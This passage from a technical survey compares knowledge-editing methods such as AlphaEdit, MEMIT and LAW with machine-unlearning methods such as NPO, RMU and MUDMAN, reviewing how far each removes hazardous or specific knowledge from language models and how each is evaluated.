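### Editing only in unused directions

That comparison comes from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, who restrict the directions in which an edit can act. They replace Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection matrix chosen so that PK₀ = 0. It follows that

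(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The output for every preserved key stays exactly the same, however large the edit. The directions that P leaves available form the null space of K₀. In the earlier one-key example, these are the directions in which c is zero, where an edit can achieve the whole requested change without changing any preserved output.

The guarantee depends on such directions existing. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the only key to preserve is (0, 1). An edit can still act along (1, 0), so it can send the key (0.8, 0.6) to any output. But suppose (0.6, 0.8) must be preserved too. Every vector in the plane is a weighted sum of the two preserved keys, so an edit that leaves their outputs unchanged can't change the output for any other key.

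Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues preserve the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, several times the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues point out that such keys typically span the whole space. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, the equivalent of c, is below 0.01 rather than exactly zero, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved keys. When Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance over 2,000 edits of Llama 3 8B, it kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. The projection is also approximate because the preserved keys are only a sample of what the model knows, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes. A developer who wants to erase virology and protect everything else faces the same constraint. Where the keys of virology are combinations of keys worth keeping, the edit must either damage the keys worth keeping or leave some virology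 in place.

AlphaEdit is still a large improvement at moderate scale. After 2,000 edits of Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

### How many edits current methods sustain

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% or 49% of the time, no better than chance. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. GPT-J's editing score recovered to 97.8% at 10,000, but Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this was genuine or an artefact of the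 evaluation. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability-based scores looked excellent, but could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this.

BetaEdit adds a penalty for leakage, protects earlier edits as well as the original knowledge, and recalculates the free directions every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues tested it under harsher conditions, editing one fact at a time and counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's first choice. On Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored zero by 5,000 edits and MEMIT by 10,000. BetaEdit still scored 73.2% at 10,000 edits, and the edited model scored 57.4% on MMLU. However, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, so general tests like MMLU can miss the loss of many specific facts.

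Other recent methods have been tested on many more edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance after two million edits but does not evaluate the models' wider performance after that many. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests up to 500,000 edits, applied 100 at a time, and finds three methods stable in most configurations. When Liu and colleagues applied one of the three, RLEdit, one fact at a time, its performance had dropped to zero by 5,000 edits. The number of edits a method sustains evidently depends on the test as well as the method.

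Some editors avoid the problem by storing corrections outside the original weights, so they can change a model's answers but remove nothing from those weights. In a test with 15,000 edits in *MEMOIR* (2025), AlphaEdit had a success rate of 2%. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate codebook, reached 99%, but only 28% on reworded questions.

Many small edits can remove a capability in the sense that enough of them will destroy nearly all of a model's capabilities. Like the blunt edit in the invented example, this isn't selective.

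### Erasing facts in bulk

Wang and colleagues adapted MEMIT to erase answers without replacing them, in a method they call LAW. Let the columns of F be the keys of the facts to erase. LAW looks for the change that disturbs the outputs for these keys as much as possible, while limiting the disturbance to the keys in general:

maximise ‖ΔF‖² subject to ‖ΔK₀‖² / ‖K₀‖² ≤ β

The number β sets the balance between erasing facts thoroughly and preserving everything else. No convenient formula gives the solution, so LAW searches for it step by step. It starts from a MEMIT edit that replaces every answer with the end-of-text marker, and sets β 10% above the disturbance that edit causes. The starting point matters, since GPT-2 XL still answered about 90% of the facts when the search started from random numbers with a fixed β. LAW works through the layers in order and drops facts from the list once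 the model can no longer answer them.

Wang and colleagues tested LAW on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with three collections of facts. The largest, which they built from Wikipedia, has 332,036 statements. Before any erasure, GPT-2 XL could complete only 26,896 of these correctly and GPT-J 40,182, so only about a tenth of the facts could be erased from either model. A fact counted as known if the right answer appeared in the next ten tokens. The last column of the table shows GPT-2 XL's average score on three tests that Wang and colleagues use to measure reasoning, which was 51.1% before any erasure.

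| Collection | Facts known before | Still known after MEMIT | Still known after LAW | Reasoning after LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE (questions and answers) | 1,212 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 51.1% |
| CounterFact | 3,680 | 19.3% | 10.9% | 48.9% |
| Wikipedia | 26,896 | 29.7% | 19.3% | 48.3% |

LAW erased all but 13.9% of the Wikipedia facts that GPT-J could recall, and lowered its average reasoning score by about two points. Three unlearning methods based on fine-tuning erased almost all of the facts from GPT-J but severely damaged the model. LAW was therefore fairly selective, though GPT-2 XL could still recall about 5,200 of the facts.

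Wang and colleagues conclude that knowledge and reasoning can be separated, but their tests only weakly support this. In one test, the model has to give the last word of a passage, and in another, a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The third consists of school science questions, which depend partly on recall. The researchers also used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but the original models solved only 2% to 4% of them, so there was hardly any mathematical ability to lose.

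### From a list of facts to a capability

To remove a capability, a list of edits must also work on rewordings of the listed prompts, and the edits mostly do. On reworded zsRE questions, LAW reduced GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4%. It was less thorough on reworded CounterFact prompts, where accuracy fell from 46.3% to 12.7%.

Implied facts are harder to change. MEMIT's edits work in only one direction, as ROME's do. Ma and colleagues found a less obvious failure when they used ROME to change the definitions of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. When a concept's definition changes, some of its former examples should no longer count. After 20 edits with PRUNE, the model gave the new definition 75.7% of the time, but the score for a corresponding change in the examples was only 25%. The model mostly kept classifying things by the old definition. These edits replaced knowledge rather than erasing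 it, but an erased definition could likewise survive in what the model had learned to do with it.

A subject area also includes many facts about the same thing, such as the symptoms, hosts and structure of one virus. Editing methods take the key from the thing's name, so these facts have nearly the same key, and a matrix can return only one output for each key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that BetaEdit works poorly when several edits are about the same thing. When they took the keys from the last word of the prompt instead, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell to 54.7% after only 300 edits, because many prompts end in the same word. A shared key might help with erasure, since disturbing one output could disrupt all the facts at once, but it would also disrupt harmless facts about that virus.

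Skills are a more basic problem. As with the times tables, erasing individual products leaves the procedure for multiplying in place. There are also too many products to list. Pairs of three-digit numbers alone give 810,000, more than twice the number of statements in the Wikipedia collection. An editor can't target the procedure for multiplying or for translating a new sentence in this way, because neither has a subject whose key the editor could look up. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not cover mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time.

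The case for erasing a list of facts is stronger when a capability consists mostly of recall, such as naming the pathogens that cause particular diseases. Erasing most of the facts then removes most of the capability, and even incomplete erasure can be useful. Suppose a task requires three facts, and each survives with the 19.3% probability that LAW achieved on the Wikipedia collection. If the losses are independent, all three facts will survive less than 1% of the time. In practice, related facts may survive together, a model may infer one from another, and a user may be able to look up whatever is missing.

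Even removing recall of facts requires a list of the facts to edit. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from about 16 million subject-relation-object statements extracted from Wikipedia, and processed one million of them. They expect erasure to be harder when the knowledge exists only as ordinary text, as is the case for much expert knowledge.

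## Is knowledge editing a form of machine unlearning?

LAW, the method that erased facts in bulk, adapts an editing formula for unlearning, so it fits in either field. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit among its unlearning approaches. However, the two fields started from different problems, and a change that meets one field's standards can fail the other's.

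### Deleting a record

Machine unlearning began with the right to erasure. If a patient withdraws a record from a hospital that has already trained a model on it, deleting the record from the database does not remove its influence on the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, under which training on a record and then unlearning it must yield the same distribution of models as never training on it.

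The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, so no one can tell from one set of weights whether the record was in the training data. Retraining from scratch without the record meets the standard. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, does not meet it, because the limit has to be above zero for the model to learn anything.

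Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. The developer also splits each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition, so retraining can start from the last weights saved before the record was added.

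With 20 equal shards, one request affects 5% of the data. The savings shrink as requests affect more shards, and sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. On a simple dataset of purchases, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting from pretrained models reduced that loss to about two points.

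This is called exact unlearning. The developer has to set up the shards before training, so this approach cannot help with existing models such as Llama 3 405B, as Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025). Approximate unlearning instead changes the weights of the finished model. Its algorithms come with proofs that, under certain assumptions, the result is similar to a retrained model.

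Many of these proofs do not carry over to language models. Some of the algorithms need the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves and has an entry for every pair of weights. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the matrix would have more than two quintillion entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the computation intractable for large language models. Researchers turned to ordinary fine-tuning, which is feasible but provides no such guarantee.

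### From records to knowledge

The target of unlearning also changed. Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, a language model can write almost anything, including text that no single training record contains. Cooper and colleagues describe how unlearning expanded from removing the influence of a model's data to also controlling what the model writes. One early project tried to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. By 2024, researchers were trying to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.

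This changed the role of the forget set, which in data deletion lists exactly the records to delete. For a subject such as virology, the set is only a sample, and the method has to generalise to knowledge the sample doesn't mention.

Most current methods train the model to minimise a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as the model changes or gets worse on the retain set. Two common retain losses are the ordinary training loss on the retain set and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that set.

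### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set to try to undo what the model learned from that set.

Gradient ascent never finishes because −log p has no upper limit. It grows as much when p falls from 1 to 0.01 as when p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the push away from the correct label is proportional to 1 − p, so an example the model has already forgotten gets about twice the push of one where p is still 0.5.

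They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. The test starts with a model fine-tuned on all 200, and the task is to make it forget some of them. Since the authors do not exist, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones makes a good filtered reference model. With gradient ascent alone, performance on other material quickly dropped to zero. On the forget set, the model briefly moved closer to the reference, then moved away from it and ended up writing gibberish.

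Negative preference optimisation (NPO) prevents this runaway. It derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. NPO keeps only the disfavoured answer. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss, averaged over the forget set, is

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. If β is 1, the multiplier has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, and the example hardly affects the weights any more. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

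Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO combined with a retain loss gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

### WMDP and RMU

While TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten specific biographies, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for forgetting hazardous subjects. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of hazardous knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with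 an attack, but a high score is less informative because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

The same team developed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output probabilities, while RMU works on the residual stream. Let h(t) be the vector at token t after some chosen layer, and h₀(t) the same vector in the original model. RMU minimises

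average of ‖h(t) − cu‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c is a scaling constant. On hazardous text, the first term drives the stream towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers process poorly. On other text, the second term keeps the stream as it was. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

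For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had used, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy before and after RMU on three open-weight models. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
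| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left the model's biology score at 43.8% and reduced its MMLU score to 51.2%.

RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly and preserved performance on college biology, but it greatly reduced scores on the virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that general Wikipedia text does not specify which parts of virology RMU should keep. They had collected harmless biology text for this purpose, but RMU worked better without it, because text too close to the target can reteach the knowledge being removed. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage. They concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps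 obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Where the mathematics coincides

| | Knowledge editing | Machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| How the target is specified | A list of prompts or facts, each with a new answer | Records to delete, or sample text that represents a subject |
| What replaces the old answer | A chosen answer, such as "Paris" for "Seattle" | Often nothing in particular; sometimes a refusal or a plausible substitute |
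| Which weights change | Usually one or a few MLP matrices | Often all of them; three layers in RMU |
| How success is judged | The new answer appears, survives rewording and leaves neighbouring facts alone | The old answer disappears, other abilities survive, and ideally the model matches a filtered reference |

These differences are smaller in the equations. Suppose that RMU could change only the second MLP matrix, W, of its chosen layer. The rest of the stream at that layer would stay fixed, so reaching cu would require one particular output from W at each forget token. Put these outputs in the columns of V_f, and let K_f and K_r hold the keys of the forget and retain tokens. Apart from the averaging, RMU's loss becomes

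‖(W + Δ)K_f − V_f‖² + α‖ΔK_r‖²

This is MEMIT's objective, with α as the weight on the old keys, so MEMIT's formula would solve this restricted version of RMU in a single calculation. In practice, RMU changes three layers by gradient descent and acts on every token of the hazardous text, while MEMIT takes its keys from the last token of a subject's name.

ROME finds its value vector v* largely by raising the probability of a new answer. Some unlearning methods similarly raise the probability of "I don't know", but they adjust the weights directly instead of optimizing a single vector.

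### An absent answer

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning differ most in what the model is meant to do after the change. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "Seattle" must raise the probability of other tokens. An edit specifies which ones, but unlearning by gradient ascent leaves this open. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) blame this for the gibberish and invented answers that unlearned models often produce.

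A model that never learned a fact still gives the true answer some probability. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) measured this on TOFU, using a reference model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. The reference model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.148. It also reproduced about 41% of their words, presumably because the answers repeat much of the question. After unlearning with gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, the average probability was about 10⁻³¹. A probability so far below the reference model's is itself a trace of the deleted data, as is a multiple-choice score far below chance.

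Yang and colleagues try to define the absence of knowledge without specifying an answer for the model to give. They compute an "energy" from the scores of all possible next tokens and train the model to have high energy on the forget set, because they take low energy to indicate a confident answer. However, adding the same number to every score changes the energy but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a change in energy need not reflect a change in the model's output, let alone in the knowledge it stores.

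### Editing towards a refusal

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of what absence looks like by choosing a new answer that stands for it. They write the goal of unlearning as an edit:

f(x) = ∅ if x is in the forget set, and f₀(x) otherwise

where f₀ is the original model and ∅, the "empty" answer, is a sentence such as "I don't know". Their reasoning is that a successfully unlearned model should respond as the original model does to questions about things it has never seen. Models trained to follow instructions normally respond to those by admitting ignorance, so any editing method can perform unlearning if its target answer is a refusal.

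They tested five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. GRACE and WISE both store their edits separately from the original weights. WISE puts them in a side memory, which the model uses for questions related to the edits. The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, and DPO, which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. They did not test NPO or RMU.

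For pretrained knowledge, the researchers used 217 questions about real authors and world facts, and tried to make each model forget 40 of them. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They first fine-tuned each model until it answered all 400 perfectly, then tried to make it forget 20. The main measure was ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer.

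Their summary score is 1 − (recall on the forget set) + (recall on the retain set). A perfect score is 2. A model that has forgotten nothing scores about 1, and so does one that can no longer answer anything. The table gives this score, calculated from the published recall figures, for all four combinations of model and data.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
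|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MEMIT | 0.99 | No result | 1.00 | No result |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| GRACE | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |

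Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge. They suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing methods suit pretrained knowledge. The table supports this only for Llama 2. On Mistral, gradient difference beat AlphaEdit on pretrained knowledge too, and an unlearning method had the highest score in three of the four columns. The comparison may favor unlearning, because two of the unlearning methods train on a retain set and the editing methods don't, although AlphaEdit protects its own sample of Wikipedia facts.

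AlphaEdit's forgetting also held up best when GPT-4 reworded the questions. On Llama 2, its recall of the forgotten pretrained answers rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while gradient difference went from 0.30 to 0.42 and WISE from 0.28 to 0.46. AlphaEdit and WISE worked with up to 100 questions to forget, far fewer than the number of facts in a subject like virology.

### Two recipes for better refusals

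Editing a model to refuse a question does not always make it refuse. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago." The model treated with gradient difference revealed the answer by giving details of Jane Austen's birth.

Li, Wang and colleagues' first remedy, which they call self-improvement, has the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit, mentioning the book or person the question is about. Twenty volunteers rated the answers from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for how well they fitted the question. The fit improved by 0.39 points for WISE and 0.23 for AlphaEdit. Trustworthiness fell by 0.23 for WISE but rose by 0.13 for AlphaEdit.

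The other remedy, query merging, is for ROME and MEMIT, which break down under many edits. It joins several questions into one long prompt and edits the model to answer that prompt with a single refusal. This is possible because "I don't know" can answer any number of questions, whereas ordinary edits each need a different answer. On Llama 2, there were 80 questions to forget, and merging them in groups of five left 16 edits. ROME then scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636. Merging made the two older editors competitive, but they scored only slightly higher than gradient difference, at 1.596.

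Hossain and Kagal got less encouraging results when they made an edit for every question about a tenth of the TOFU authors. They counted a method as successful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the edited model and the reference on the forget set. ROME passed when the new answer was the word "dummy", but its overall score on other material was 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference. When the new answers were more natural, the edited model often produced no output.

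IKE, which places examples of the desired answers in the prompt, passed the test when those answers were deliberately wrong and kept a score of 0.473, but it changes no weights. WISE preserved almost all of the model's knowledge, including what it was meant to remove, partly because the software did not apply its edits while the model was generating text. All four unlearning methods in this comparison also failed the test, so the results favour neither field.

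### What a refusal leaves behind

One objection to using editing for unlearning is that training a model to refuse gives it a new answer but may leave the association between Jane Austen and the novel in its weights. With GRACE and WISE, anyone with access to the model could discard the additions. Hossain and Kagal cite a 2023 study in which Patil and colleagues recovered answers deleted with ROME and MEMIT, both from the models' internal vectors and by rewording the questions.

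*Editing as Unlearning* cannot settle whether editing is a form of unlearning, because it measures only the model's outputs. Its summary score also rewards a recall of zero on the forget set, although the TOFU reference model, which never learned the material, had a recall of 0.41. A method can therefore approach a perfect score by behaving less like that reference model.

Li, Wang and colleagues make a more modest case for editing as a baseline than their title suggests, and they call their work a preliminary study. They argue that editing methods take little compute and are improving quickly, that unlearning papers rarely compare against them, and that many of the usual baselines, such as gradient ascent, come from image classification. A clear refusal is also more useful to the person asking than gibberish. These arguments hold even if an edit removes nothing. If a new unlearning method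 can't outperform an edit that only teaches the model to refuse, its benchmark results give no evidence of removal.

The objection also applies to much of unlearning. DPO trains the model to refuse, and gradient ascent only lowers the probability of particular strings. A model could satisfy either objective while retaining the knowledge behind the answer.

### Data, knowledge and outputs

Cooper and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" now covers incompatible goals. They distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs. They class model editing as suppression, along with most of what researchers call unlearning in language models. They suggest that these methods have more in common with alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, than with deletion.

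Knowledge complicates this division. Cooper and colleagues use the term "latent information" for patterns that a model learns across many examples, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A developer can delete a document from a training set, but no single document contains the pattern, and there is no agreed way to identify which documents to delete to remove a concept. Removing one of the three things that people want gone (data, knowledge and outputs) may therefore leave the others in place.

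Removing data from a model may not stop it from outputting the same information. A model retrained without someone's phone number can still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model trained without a patient's records might infer the patient's illness from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt. Suppressing an output may leave the data's influence in place, and would probably not satisfy a law that required removing that influence.

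Deleting more data helps only up to a point. In Cooper and colleagues' Spiderman example, deleting every copyrighted picture of him that a developer can find would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but would ruin the model for other purposes. Anyone who builds a filtered reference model for a capability faces the same problem.

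On this account, using ROME to make a model refuse a question counts as unlearning if the goal is to stop the model from answering it. The edit would not satisfy the hospital patient, whose record shaped weights that the edit didn't change. For a developer worried about biological weapons, the model's output matters more than any training record, but if the developer releases the weights, the knowledge stored in them matters too.

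## How do unlearning methods choose which weights to change, and does the choice help?

ROME changes one weight matrix and RMU changes three layers, while gradient ascent usually changes every weight in the model. An update that changes fewer weights should do less accidental damage, provided they are the right ones. Many unlearning methods therefore first locate the weights that matter most to the target, as editing methods do, and then update only those.

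### Fisher information

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) picks out weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed it for image classifiers. They measure importance by Fisher information, which for a weight θᵢ and a dataset D is

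Fᵢ(D) = average over D of (∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)²

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A high value means that a small change to the weight would alter the predictions a lot. SSD then applies one rule to every weight:

if Fᵢ(forget) > α Fᵢ(all), multiply θᵢ by λ Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(forget), or by 1 if that is smaller

With α = 10 and λ = 1, the settings for several of the experiments, a weight that is five times as important to the forget set as to all the data does not change, while one that is 20 times as important shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The method takes little compute because it involves no training. The developer makes one pass over the training data, stores one number per weight, and then makes only a pass over the forget set for each request.

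SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget rockets, one of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection. On a small network called ResNet18, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. SSD took two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining.

SSD matched retraining less closely when rockets were only part of a broader class of vehicles. A classifier retrained without rockets still put 10.7% of rocket images in the right class, because rockets resemble other vehicles, compared with 2.2% after SSD. SSD had removed some general knowledge of vehicles that the retrained classifier kept. Foster and colleagues also warn that performance will degrade after enough unlearning requests, since SSD has no step that repairs the damage.

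### Gradient saliency masks

A simpler rule looks only at the forget set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the gradient of the forget loss once and keep the weights where it is large:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_forget / ∂θᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

An existing unlearning method then updates only the weights with mᵢ = 1. The mask requires one extra gradient computation over the forget set and one bit of storage per weight. Combined with training on random labels, the mask brought image classifiers close to retrained ones. It also almost always stopped an image generator from producing harmful pictures.

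The weakness of this rule is that a weight used for all kinds of text can also have a large gradient on the forget set. SSD's ratio would exclude such a weight, but the saliency mask includes it.

*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the mask to language models that give socially biased answers. Its method, Selective Disentanglement Unlearning, takes the gradients from a "shadow" copy of the model fine-tuned on biased answers. In each selected layer, the threshold is γ = μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient sizes and k is a constant. The method then flips a few mask entries at random, fine-tunes a second copy on fair answers, and uses that copy to calculate a correction for the masked weights. The method requires two fine-tuning runs, plus a covariance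 calculation for each layer.

On Mistral 7B, the method matched gradient ascent on fairness and scored 62.6% higher on reasoning. Gradient ascent is a weak baseline for reasoning, however, because it damaged reasoning more than any other method in the comparison. The experiment compared whole methods, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the mask.

MemFlex, another method for language models, uses both sets. It selects a group of weights if

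‖g_f‖ > σ and cos(g_f, g_r) < μ

where g_f and g_r are the group's gradients on the forget and retain sets, and σ and μ are here just thresholds. The first condition requires the group to matter to the target. The second requires the two gradients to point in different directions. The cost is several gradient computations on each set.

### Selecting components by their function

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, select whole components by their role in recalling a fact. Earlier research on how models recall athletes' sports found much the same two stages that Meng and colleagues had inferred. MLP layers look up the athlete's sport, and later components extract it from the residual stream as an answer. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage would leave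 the sport in the residual stream, where other components might still read it.

They therefore searched for the lookup stage directly. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. Probes work only when there are few possible answers, so they were unsuitable for the varied facts in CounterFact. For those facts, they used path patching, which corrupts the signal between two components and measures how much the answer changes. They first found the components that write the answer, then the MLP layers that act through them.

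If S(c) is the importance of component c, each selection rule takes the form

select c if |S(c)| > τ

with τ set so that competing rules select the same number of weights. The main cost is human effort, because someone has to repeat the analysis for each model and each kind of fact.

### Disruption Masking

Disruption Masking chooses which weights to change at every step, whereas the rules described so far choose them before the update starts. Its inventors developed it after seeing how far the effects of unlearning can spread. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, their progress report, describes how making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy.

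The effect was somewhat stronger for countries near France, with exceptions, and very weak in languages with other alphabets. It applied only to correct answers, so "Paris" did not become less likely as the capital of Italy. The researchers suspect that the model was mostly losing its ability to interpret the English word "capital" in this context. If biology answers disappear for a similar reason, retraining on unrelated biology could restore them by repairing the general concepts that the answers depend on.

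In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this damage instead of repairing it with a retain loss afterwards. For each weight, let g_u be the gradient of the unlearning loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. The gradient they apply is

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

Training moves each weight against its gradient. If a weight's unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign, a small step that helps unlearning also lowers the retain loss. The signs agree for about half the weights. In practice, the retain gradient g_r is a running average over many batches, which takes no more memory than storing a single retain gradient.

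Here is an invented example with four weights and a step size of 0.1. Each weight changes by −0.1 × g_u, and the effect on the retain loss is roughly that change multiplied by g_r.

| Weight | g_u | g_r | Change without mask | Effect on retain loss | Change with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.012 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | +0.04 | +0.032 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.005 | 0 |
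| 4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.03 | −0.012 | +0.03 |

With the mask, the retain loss falls by 0.024 instead of rising by 0.013, but the unlearning loss falls by only 0.045 instead of 0.086. The mask is also crude because it completely blocks the update to weight 3, which would have helped unlearning a good deal and done very little harm.

An alternative, A-GEM, removes only the part of the unlearning gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient as a whole. In this example, it would leave the retain loss unchanged and keep about 98% of the unlearning progress, but the progress report found that Disruption Masking worked better. One possible reason is that A-GEM allows harm from changing one weight if a benefit from changing another offsets it, and the two may not cancel out on text outside the retain sample.

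### What the mask gained

The full method, MUDMAN, also keeps the size of the unlearning gradient constant and computes that gradient on an "adversary", a copy of the model that trains on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning soon switches off the relevant parts of a model, after which gradients no longer identify them. In the adversary these parts are active again, so unlearning can continue.

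MUDMAN was tested on three models with up to about a billion parameters, using Python code and biology text as targets. After a fixed amount of retraining, it was 40% better at preventing recovery than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also uses an adversary. Most of the improvement came from the mask.

The biology result is less impressive in absolute terms. Replying to a comment on the progress report, one of the researchers called the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy "underwhelming" and attributed it mainly to unlearning that was still not selective enough. To limit side effects, the researchers allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, but they left out all questions on biology and health, where side effects were most likely.

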